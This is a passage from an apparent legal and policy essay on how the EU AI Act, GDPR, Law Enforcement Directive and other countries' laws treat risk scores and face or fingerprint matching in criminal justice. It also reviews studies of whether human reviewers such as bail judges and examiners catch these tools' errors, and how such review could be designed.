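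The Commission's examples do not include probabilistic genotyping, but by the same reasoning this DNA software would probably fall outside point 6, because a likelihood ratio compares two explanations of the findings and does not rate the evidence as reliable or unreliable. It is also uncertain whether simple tools count as "AI systems". The act's preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, and a points table like the PSA's arguably does only that. DNA programs and hand-built risk scores, two of the tools that have caused the most litigation in the United States, might therefore not be subject to the high-risk duties in Europe.

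In *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, decides whether the system qualifies for an exemption, and must document that assessment and register the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the July amendment to the act, reduced the information that providers must register, although national authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

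Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The Commission does not apply the ban to tools used after an arrest or conviction, because by then there are verifiable facts linking the person to a crime. The tool that scored the man would therefore be high-risk but lawful, assuming it counts as AI.

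### Logs, instructions and human oversight

Once the duties apply, Article 12 will require high-risk systems to record events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the log must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. All of this would be useful to a second expert, but the minimum does not include the full candidate list or the image used in a search that found nothing. If an operator searched with four edited versions of a face without success and got a match on the fifth search, the log might show all five searches but contain only the image used in the last one.

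Deployers, the bodies that use a system under their own authority, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws may require a longer one. Six months would be too short for many criminal cases, since a trial or appeal can come years after a search.

Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions that describe the system's accuracy, its limits and how to interpret its output. A defendant has no right under Article 13 to see them, so his lawyer would have to request them under national disclosure rules.

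The duty of human oversight is similarly indirect. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what the system's design must enable the overseer to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
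- stop the system

Under Article 26, the deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. None of these provisions sets a minimum time for review or requires the overseer to record reasons for agreeing with the system. The judge in the example could override the score, so the system may comply with Article 14 even if he never seriously considered doing so.

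The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, where the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Under the recital explaining this rule, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, one of the two can be the person operating the system, and it may be enough for the software to log their separate checks automatically. The rule does not expressly require that the second person be unaware of the first one's conclusion, although that precaution would make the second check most independent.

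The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match is most likely to lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border in these fields, so the protection depends largely on what each country decides.

Article 26 adds rules for searches of recorded images. Police must request authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. They do not need authorisation for the initial identification of a suspect from verifiable facts linked to the crime, which is a common reason for running a face search. They must document each use in the police file and may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the match. An officer who finds any other supporting evidence, however weak, can argue that he did not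 rely solely on the software.

### Can anyone use Article 86 yet?

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person the right to obtain from the deployer of an AI system "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (European Commission, *Article 86*). The right applies when the deployer based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than critical infrastructure systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law may make exceptions.

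It is hard to work out when people can use this right. Most of the act began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the amendment did not change its starting date, and it has formally applied since August 2026.

However, it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes a listed system high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. Arguably, the list in Annex III is enough. Lawmakers delayed the other duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and a court does not need a technical standard to explain its own decision.

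Even if that argument succeeds, Article 111(2) creates another obstacle. Under it, the regulation "shall apply to operators" of high-risk systems introduced before the relevant part of Chapter III applies only if the system's design later changes significantly. "Operators" includes deployers, and the only exception concerns the banned practices in Article 5. Every tool a court uses today was introduced before December 2027. Article 86 therefore does not cover a tool that is not yet high-risk, and Article 111(2) appears to exempt the court if the tool is high-risk.

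The man's lawyer could reply that the exemption is meant to protect existing products from new technical requirements, not to suspend a remedy. The amendment's recitals partly support this reading, because they concern design changes and certification. But the operative text is broader, so a request made now would probably fail.

For tools intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, a date also given in FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). This postponement gives authorities a reason to buy early, because a court that starts using a new risk tool in November 2027 could have almost three years before it must comply, while one that introduces the same tool a month later, as a new product, would have to comply at once.

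No court had ruled on Article 86 by February 2025, when Hospes and colleagues completed their study for the Austrian government. They noted that a Bulgarian court had referred a question about it to the Court of Justice in *Yettel Bulgaria*.

### The older rules on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has covered automated decisions since 2018, whether or not the program counts as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

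Article 15(1)(h) gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result. Two judgments about credit scores have largely answered that question.

*SCHUFA* (2023) concerned a German woman who was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, because the bank had refused the loan. If that were right, only the bank would have to explain the score, even though SCHUFA had calculated it.

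The Court of Justice closed this gap by treating the score itself as the automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. According to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), the judgment extends Article 22 to some decisions that are only partly automated.

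In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but the company could give a counterfactual explanation by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome.

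If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access in such cases. This is a better procedure than the one Loomis faced, because someone other than the vendor decides whether secrecy is justified. The explanation must also contain more than Article 86 requires, since a company can hardly explain how it used someone's data without identifying the data that mattered.

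However, the man in the example cannot use either article of the GDPR, because the Law Enforcement Directive applies when police or courts handle personal data to investigate or prosecute crimes or to carry out sentences. Article 11 of the directive bans solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises the decisions and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. The article contains no express right to contest the decision. The preamble mentions an explanation, but the directive's right of access, unlike the GDPR's, does not include information about the "logic involved".

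EU law therefore gives a woman refused a €10 phone contract a clearer right to an explanation than a man held in prison before trial. Criminal defendants do have protections that phone customers lack, including a lawyer, a hearing and usually an appeal. These help defendants dispute the reasons for their detention, but do not guarantee that anyone will explain the score.

The Court of Justice has occasionally filled such gaps by relying on fundamental rights. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), it held that states could not use self-learning systems to screen air passengers' data for signs of terrorism and serious crime, partly because passengers might be unable to find out why a program had selected them and so lose an effective remedy. The ruling interpreted the directive that allows this screening and requires its criteria to be set in advance, so it does not ban machine learning throughout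 criminal justice. A defence lawyer could still use its reasoning to challenge an unexplained score.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR. The new version would list the circumstances in which companies and public bodies may make solely automated decisions, instead of describing a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. This proposal is separate from the July 2026 regulation, which amended the AI Act and two product safety laws but not Article 22. The existing wording remains in force unless Parliament and the Council adopt the change.

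### Two minutes with the file

On these facts, the decision was probably not solely automated, because a person with legal authority read the file and signed the order. European data protection authorities have said in guidance on the GDPR that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer should consider all the relevant data. Two minutes is some evidence of a token review, but bail decisions can be that quick without any software. The judge may have seen a serious charge and a recent escape, and decided before he reached the score.

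The man would have a better argument if he could show a pattern of judges following the score. Suppose judges in that court detained 98 of the last 100 defendants with high scores, including several whose files otherwise strongly supported release. His lawyer could then rely on *SCHUFA* and argue that the score was the decision because the judges drew strongly on it. The 98 cases alone would not prove this, since a good tool and careful judges should often agree. He would need the court's records to find the cases in which the rest of the file contradicted the score. The Court of Justice would also have to extend its reading of the GDPR to the similar wording of the directive.

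The decision was almost certainly taken on the basis of the output, because the judge cited the score among his reasons. This is the test in Article 86, and it makes no difference how long he spent on the decision. The right can cover tools whose role ranges from merely advisory to decisive, as AlgoSoc points out, and this breadth is its main advantage over Article 22.

But Article 86 also requires the deployer to have made the decision. The probation service ran the tool, and the judge made the order. If only the service is the deployer, the man may have no claim against either. *SCHUFA* closed much the same gap for credit scores. The Court of Justice could treat the judge as a deployer too, because the court uses the output under its own authority. A country that wants this right to be effective in its courts would do better to specify in national law that a judge who uses such output is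 a deployer.

If the man overcame that problem and the question of dates, the court would have to tell him that the score contributed to his detention and what the other main reasons were. He might learn this from an ordinary written decision. Lawyers still dispute whether he could also demand the facts behind the score and the weight given to each.

Under the two tests, the detention would have been unlawful without a specific law and safeguards if no judge had read the file, but two minutes of reading may be enough to remove that protection. An authority that wants to avoid Article 11 therefore has a reason to add a person to the process, but much less reason to make sure that person does anything useful.

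He would also struggle to find an outside body to complain to. To protect judges' independence, data protection authorities do not supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity. An appeal is usually his only realistic option.

### The same case under other laws

| Law | What it provides | The two-minute decision |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, Law 132/2025 | Only a judge may interpret the law, evaluate facts and evidence, and make the order | Formally valid, because a judge made it |
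| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Safeguards for significant decisions without "meaningful human involvement" | Depends on whether two minutes was meaningful |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Information and remedies for decisions that AI made or "substantially informed" | Probably covered |
| Brazil, National Council of Justice Resolution 615/2025 | No predictions of reoffending from a person's traits or behaviour in the reasoning of court decisions | The judge could not rely on the score |
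| United States | No general right | Depends on state law and due process |

Italy's rule is closest to a pure right to a human decision. It reserves both the evaluation of evidence and the final order for the judge rather than software. The man could argue that this judge had handed over part of the evaluation, but that would be hard to prove because the law does not specify how much independent work a judge must do.

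The UK inherited the EU's general restriction on solely automated decisions, but a 2025 act now mostly allows them, subject to safeguards. The person affected must be given information about the decision and be able to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, and similar rules apply to police and other criminal justice bodies, with exceptions.

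The British test still improves on the word "solely" in one respect. Anyone deciding whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which directs attention to what the person contributed. However, the government can make regulations that define meaningful involvement for particular types of case, and a generous definition could allow a token review to count again.

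The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its convention for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must ensure that people affected by an AI system with significant effects on human rights can get enough information to contest a decision. The convention covers decisions that AI "substantially informed", so the protection still applies when a judge signs the decision. Its wording is probably the best of the five for cases like the man's. But the convention creates duties for states, so he would usually need a national law that carries them out.

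Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, bars them from supporting decisions with AI that predicts crime or reoffending from people's traits or behaviour. It also prohibits systems whose data and results people cannot review. A ban is much easier to enforce than a standard of meaningful review, since a lawyer only has to show that the prediction appears in the judge's reasoning, not how carefully the judge read the file. But judges must then fall back on their own predictions, which may be less accurate and are no easier to test.

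The United States has no general right to an explanation or a human decision, though some laws cover particular fields. Lenders, for example, must give specific reasons for refusing credit. A federal judge must state the reasons for a sentence, but this does not require anyone to explain a score that influenced the judge. Defendants otherwise rely on due process and on limits set by individual courts, such as those in *Loomis*.

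### Is a human decision the right thing to ask for?

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq finds the usual arguments for such a right weak, including the arguments that people decide more accurately than machines and that they can give reasons. People are no more accurate on many prediction tasks, and human judgment has biases of its own. A judge may not know what really influenced him, and his written reasons may be a justification worked out afterwards. A human decision-maker may also give someone very little chance to be heard.

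Huq also points out that the line between human and machine decisions is unclear. People choose the training data, the outcome to predict and the cut-off, so a machine's decision depends on many human ones. He would prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision that also respects due process, privacy and equality.

Huq's criticism of a bare right to have a person involved is persuasive. The man in the example had a judge, and that may not have helped him. But Huq's alternative, a right to calibration, is weak in individual cases, because even a perfectly calibrated tool can give a man the wrong score if his record contains someone else's missed court date. The right would help him only if he could also correct the record and get a new result.

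Another argument for human judges does not depend on accuracy. Detention is an exercise of state power, and many people think someone who can be held accountable for it should have to justify it to the person detained. Better predictions would not meet that demand, and neither would a judge who signs the order without thinking about it. The argument therefore supports a duty to give real reasons more than it supports a requirement that a human sign the order.

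Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, also law professors, argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that the United States should create an individual right to contest AI decisions, based on its long tradition of due process. They see this right as a supplement to audits and other checks on the whole system, because a system that passes an audit can still be wrong about one person.

A right to contest an automated decision can vary in two ways. The law can set precise rules, such as a 30-day deadline for a reply, or a flexible standard, such as a fair opportunity to respond. It can also provide only a procedure, or set substantive grounds on which the person is entitled to win. The second choice matters a great deal for risk scores. If a defendant proves that two of the 12 arrests on his record belong to someone else, a procedure guarantees only that an official will consider his complaint.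 A substantive right could require the agency to delete the two arrests, recalculate his score and reconsider his detention.

A right to contest leaves the affected person to challenge the decision, and that person may have little money or be in custody. The challenge comes too late for someone who has already spent a week in jail. The official who hears it might also defer to the score, as the first one did, in which case Huq's doubts apply again.

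Even so, a right to contest is a better goal for court tools than a right to a human decision alone. Defendants in most countries already have a human judge and some way to appeal. They more often lack access to the facts entered into the tool, a new run with corrected facts, and an answer to their specific objection. The GDPR's express right to contest covers only some solely automated decisions, and Article 86 of the AI Act provides only an explanation. A law that gave defendants those three things whenever a score influenced the outcome would have helped the man in the example, however long the judge had spent reading his file.

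## Does human review catch a tool's errors?

A law that requires a person to check a tool's output reduces errors only if that person corrects more errors than they introduce. Suppose a tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer who checks every case corrects 15 of the errors but overturns 38 correct results. Errors then rise from 50 to 73.

This reviewer is not especially careless. She overturns 30% of the wrong results and only 4% of the correct ones. But there are 19 correct results for every wrong one, so her few mistakes among the correct results outnumber her corrections. For a yes-or-no result, review reduces the number of errors only if

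r / w > (1 − e) / e

Here e is the share of results that are wrong before review, r is the share of wrong results that the reviewer overturns, and w is the share of correct results that she overturns. The right-hand side rises as e falls, so the reviewer of a more accurate tool has to be more selective. With e at 5%, the right-hand side is 19, and this reviewer's ratio is 7.5. If the tool had been wrong in 200 cases, she would have corrected 60 errors and added 32, and the total number of errors would have fallen to 172.

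A reviewer can be selective about which outputs she corrects if she has information that the tool lacks, such as a hospital letter explaining a missed court date. She can also be selective if she has some skill at telling the tool's good outputs from its bad ones, such as knowing that the software does badly with blurred images. Without either, her corrections are close to random, and random corrections add errors whenever the tool is right more than half the time.

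The count gives all errors equal weight, which a court may not accept. If the 15 errors were false face matches and the 38 were true matches that she rejected, she spared 15 innocent people an investigation but lost 38 good leads, a trade-off some people would accept.

Automation bias is the opposite problem. A reviewer who accepts every output leaves all 50 errors in place, and her approval may make them harder to challenge.

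### Kentucky's bail recommendations

In 2011, Kentucky scored defendants with 12 questions worth up to 24 points, and told judges only whether the risk was low, moderate or high. That June, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, who made up 90% of cases. In the months before the law, judges waived money bail in 32% of those cases (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*, Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis).

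Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that full compliance would have raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial by 37 percentage points. The share actually rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a larger response in judges' decisions. Decisions without money bail became about 50% more common in the low and moderate groups. The two results are compatible because some of the people spared money bail would have paid it and gone home anyway.

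Albright tested whether judges were responding to the prediction or to the recommendation. The scoring method did not change in June 2011, so she compared defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk, who now had a recommendation of no money bail, with those just above it, who had no recommendation. The law also told judges to consider the score, which some may have ignored before, but Albright estimated that they had already been using it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she concluded that the recommendation alone had made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases.

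She also looked at people charged with minor offences who had none of the listed risk factors. A "low risk" label gave the judge no new information about them, yet the rate of lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points.

She argues that this happened because the recommendation reduced the judge's share of the blame. People can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge jails someone who would have come to court. After the law passed, a judge who released the wrong person could point out that the legislature had recommended it. The theoretical paper *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* describes how the same concern about blame can make a judge reluctant to overrule a high-risk rating.

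A judge's agreement with a tool is therefore weak evidence that the judge checked the result and thought it was right. In Kentucky the pressure was to release people, but a tool that recommends detention could similarly protect a judge who detains people.

### Virginia's sentencing scores

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people who scored just on either side of the cut-off for recommending an alternative punishment. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so the recommendation probably caused the difference.

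But judges gave an alternative punishment to fewer than half of the people for whom the tool recommended it. Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change. Overall incarceration for nonviolent offenders stayed the same, because shorter sentences for people with low scores balanced longer ones for people with high scores. If the scores had helped judges identify the people most likely to reoffend, recidivism should have fallen, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did. The version published five years later (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) also reports no detectable gain in public safety.

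Many of the judges' departures from the score were for reasons other than predicted risk. Young people reoffend more often, so they had high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points compared with older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had fully complied with the tool.

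A judge who gives a lenient sentence to a 19-year-old correctly scored as high risk has overruled a good prediction but has not necessarily made a bad decision, because a sentence also depends on how much the defendant is to blame. Other departures from the score are harder to defend. In the courts where the tool seemed to have the most influence, racial disparities in sentencing grew, partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score.

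The tool also gave judges little useful information. Even a model the researchers built under ideal conditions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. Judges used the scores less over time, which may have been a reasonable response.

### One score in two randomised trials

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a randomized trial of the PSA, the points-based bail score, in Dane County, Wisconsin, as the first real-world field experiment of its kind. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court commissioners who set bail there received the score and a recommendation in a randomly chosen half of hearings.

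In a second trial, in four Utah counties, judges made the first bail decision from a file, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. The file contained the charges, the arresting officer's sworn statement, any criminal records the judge looked up and, for about half of the defendants, the PSA.

The table shows how often the decision to require cash bail matched the tool's recommendation. The Dane County figures come from interim data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), and the Utah figures come from *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026).

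| Trial | First arrests | Agreement when the judge did not see the score | Agreement when the judge saw it | Harsher on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | 1,891 | 70% | 76% | The tool |
| Utah | 9,855 | 42% | 48% | The judges |

In both places, seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 6 percentage points. Without the comparison group, an observer might have mistaken the 76% agreement in Dane County for deference and the 48% in Utah for defiance. Most of the difference between the two places existed before the judges saw any score. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that judges with access to the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but in the interim data that is the agreement rate for judges who did not see it.

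Measuring whether the decisions improved is harder. If a judge requires cash bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done without it. Because defendants were randomly assigned to have a score or not, Ben-Michael and colleagues could still estimate the difference in error rates between the two groups. They counted it as an error to require cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or not to require it from someone who would have missed court or committed a crime.

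In Dane County, showing judges the tool's score made no significant difference to their error rate. The researchers looked separately at cases in which the tool did and did not recommend cash bail, and found no sign that it had helped judges recognize which recommendations to overrule. However, following the tool automatically would have been worse, because it would have required cash bail from more people who did not need it. The judges' discretion therefore protected some defendants from an overly harsh tool.

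Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that commissioners who had the tool's score changed some decisions in the direction of its advice, but the final results were similar with and without it. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45% avoided cash bail when the commissioner had the score and 58% when the commissioner did not. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

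Danser and colleagues offer two likely but uncertain reasons. The first is that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County. The second is that bail seemed to make little difference, since only about 5% of defendants would misbehave without cash bail but behave well with it. The trial therefore cannot show that the commissioners reviewed the scores badly, because even perfect review of a perfect score would have achieved little if bail could influence so few defendants.

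In Utah, when the judges could not see the tool's recommendation, they required cash bail from about 80% of the people for whom it recommended release without cash bail. When they could see it, they required cash bail from about 72%. The rates that Imai and colleagues give for each combination of decision and recommendation imply that about 16% of defendants had a new arrest or citation within two years when the judge had no score, and about 17% when the judge had one. That difference could also be due to chance.

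The tool's benefit in Utah depends on how much harm cash bail does. Imai and colleagues compared the decisions under many assumptions about how much harm cash bail, crime and unnecessary detention cause. The more harm they attributed to bail, the more often the decisions made with the score were better, because those decisions were more lenient. Under other assumptions, the data did not show whether decisions were better with or without the score. An agency that claims its reviewers improve decisions should therefore say what it counts as a better decision.

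### Which judges improve on the tool?

These averages can hide a few very good reviewers. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who often overrode an algorithm's recommendations. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that they would not mistake a strict judge for an accurate one. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, for example, they estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 70% with the lowest risk scores.

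On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar kinds of defendant. They seemed to differ in how they used facts the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to aggravating factors, which predicted more. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the better judges placed more importance on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

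This directly supports the first condition for useful review. Extra information helped a few judges and misled most of the rest, so an agency cannot assume that review works just because the judge knows more than the tool. The sample was small (62 judges, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi), but the results were similar for several definitions of misconduct.

This study and the Dane County one compared judges with tools in different ways, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant. The Dane County comparison, in which the judges did better than the tool alone, used the PSA's actual recommendations, which were harsher than the judges' decisions. A tool can rank people well and still recommend detention for too many of them. The two places also used different tools and different judges.

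Experiments with members of the public show a similar weakness. In a 2019 study, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people online to predict defendants' behaviour, with or without a risk score. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, people who saw the score predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone. Green and Chen also found that participants could not reliably judge the accuracy of their own predictions or the algorithm's, which is the second skill a reviewer can use. The scores influenced predictions about Black and white defendants differently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a 2019 experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, in which people changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in only 7% of cases.

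Judges often reject the advice that comes with risk scores, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say. They conclude that judges show little sign of relying too heavily on the scores, and that Virginia's experience should ease fears of automation bias. However, frequent rejection does not show that judges choose well which advice to reject, and Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that most do not. It also does not show what would happen with fingerprints or faces, where a reviewer has fewer legal reasons to disagree with the computer.

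### Fingerprints and faces

In an experiment reported in 2012, Itiel Dror and colleagues put 3,680 lists of search results into the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners and varied the position of the matching print. Its position affected how likely the examiners were to wrongly rule it out or call it inconclusive. They were also more likely to identify the wrong person near the top of the list, even when the right one appeared further down.

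Examiners have some reason to consider a candidate's rank, because good software usually puts the true match near the top. But an examiner who treats rank as evidence and then reports the comparison as independent has counted the software's ranking twice.

Skilled examiners can still be very accurate. In a 2025 study by Austin Hicklin and colleagues, 156 examiners compared pairs of prints from automated searches. They wrongly declared a match for about 0.2% of the non-matching pairs and wrongly ruled one out for about 4.2% of the matching pairs. But they knew they were being tested and may have been more careful than in everyday work.

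People who check faces do much worse. In 2015, David White and colleagues tested students and Australian passport officers on lists of candidates produced by face recognition software. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specialist facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate. An agency that counts any trained officer as a reviewer may therefore overestimate how well review protects against errors.

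In a 2020 experiment by John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin, 376 volunteers rated the similarity of pairs of faces. Some first saw a label giving an earlier decision, "same" or "different". The label moved their ratings by a full step on the scale, whether they thought the decision came from a computer or a person. They still distinguished matching from non-matching pairs as well as volunteers who saw no label, so they had looked at the faces but changed how much resemblance they required. A warning to look carefully would probably not have corrected this shift.

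### When a witness confirms a false match

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A face search had returned an old driving licence photograph of him as the ninth candidate. Police had then shown six pictures, including his, to a security contractor who had watched the video of the theft but had not witnessed it. She chose Williams, and police treated her choice as confirmation, although she could only compare images, as the software had already done.

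Witnesses who were present can make the same mistake. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a facial recognition search produced her photograph and the victim identified her from it. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in 2025 after a search listed him as a possible match and the victim chose his picture, although he was about eight inches taller than the man she had described.

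These confirmations are weak because a face search selects people who resemble the offender. In an invented example, police have 11 candidates, one of whom is guilty, so each has about a 9% chance of being the offender. A witness picks the guilty person from a set of photographs 60% of the time. If the witness would pick an innocent suspect only 5% of the time, a positive identification raises the probability of guilt to about 55%. But if the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom the witness would pick 30% of the time, the probability rises to only about 17%.

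A useful check would rely on evidence other than appearance, such as phone location records, a receipt, a height measurement or fingerprints. These could rule out a lookalike who was elsewhere or is the wrong height. *The Washington Post* reported in January 2025 that 15 of the 23 police departments whose records it could examine had arrested people after face matches without independent evidence linking them to the crime. Many of those arrests broke the departments' own rules. Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face match, or because of a photo line-up that follows directly from one.

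### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks many oversight rules do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from several countries and argued that they depend on abilities people have not shown, such as noticing when a prediction is wrong and judging how much weight to give it.

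In his view, the rules then make a flawed tool seem acceptable, because the agency can answer every objection by saying that a person makes the final decision. He thinks they also shift blame to the employee who failed to correct the tool, and away from the officials who bought it and the company that sold it.

The second claim is compatible with Albright's finding that a recommendation protects the judge, because whether review shifts blame towards or away from the reviewer depends on what the agency officially told him to do. Kentucky's legislature endorsed a particular choice, so judges who made it were protected from blame. A detective is usually told not to rely on a face match alone, so if he does, the department can blame him and keep the software.

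Green's claim about human ability is well supported for risk scores and for untrained people who check faces, but it is too broad to cover all review. The judges in Dane County made fewer unnecessary demands for cash bail than the tool would have, specialist facial examiners did better than other people, and one in ten judges in Angelova and colleagues' study improved on the algorithm. Those results favour choosing and testing reviewers over abandoning review.

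He proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and then to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should be able to examine both before the agency goes ahead. This would reverse the usual order, in which an agency adopts the tool and names a reviewer, and outsiders later try to show that the review failed. The main objection is that a proper test takes time. Dane County's trial lasted two and a half years, plus two more of follow-up, and software can change a good deal in that period. But an agency could test its reviewers in weeks on fingerprint and face comparisons, where the right answer can be known in advance.

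### Designing a better check

A reviewer who writes down her own answer before seeing the tool's cannot adjust it to fit. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar methods in 2021, and found that they reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. Participants liked the most effective versions least, so busy staff may try to avoid them. The first answer also has to stay on record, because otherwise the reviewer can replace it after seeing the tool's result and nobody will know that she disagreed.

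For fingerprints, this means the examiner marks the features of the crime-scene print before looking at any candidate print. In a bail case, the judge could read the file and record a provisional decision before seeing the score. This would show how often the score changed the decision, though it would not make the judge more accurate. A court could then collect much of the information for which the trials needed a comparison group.

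**Blind verification.** In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whom an automated search had listed as one of 20 candidates. Other FBI examiners, who knew that a colleague had already identified Mayfield, confirmed the match, and so did a court-appointed expert. Spanish police later linked the print to another man.

Blind verification withholds the first examiner's conclusion from the second. The best evidence for it comes from Bradford Ulery and colleagues, who tested 169 examiners in 2011. Five examiners made false identifications, and no two made the same one, so a second, independent examination would have caught them all. It would also have caught most of the wrongly excluded matches. The method works less well if supervisors ask for a second opinion only after a positive match, because the second examiner can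 then infer the answer from the request, so verifiers need to receive some exclusions too. The same poor image, or two people who really do look alike, can also mislead a second examiner.

Dror's results suggest that examiners should see the candidates in random order, without scores. This takes longer, because an examiner can no longer start with the most likely candidate, and it withholds the information in the software's ranking. A laboratory could reveal the ranking once the examiner has recorded a conclusion about every candidate. If the ranking and the examiner's conclusions disagree, another examiner could look at the case without knowing which result came from the software.

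Hiding the score makes less sense for a bail judge, who has no independent way to measure the risk. Separating the prediction from the recommendation may be more useful. Albright's results imply that a prediction alone would influence the judge less than a prediction with a recommended decision.

**Planted test cases.** When errors are rare, reviewers stop expecting them. In a 2005 experiment on visual search, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in 100 did. Planting known errors in reviewers' work leads them to expect errors more and makes it possible to measure how many they catch. The Houston Forensic Science Center already mixes test cases into its examiners' normal work.

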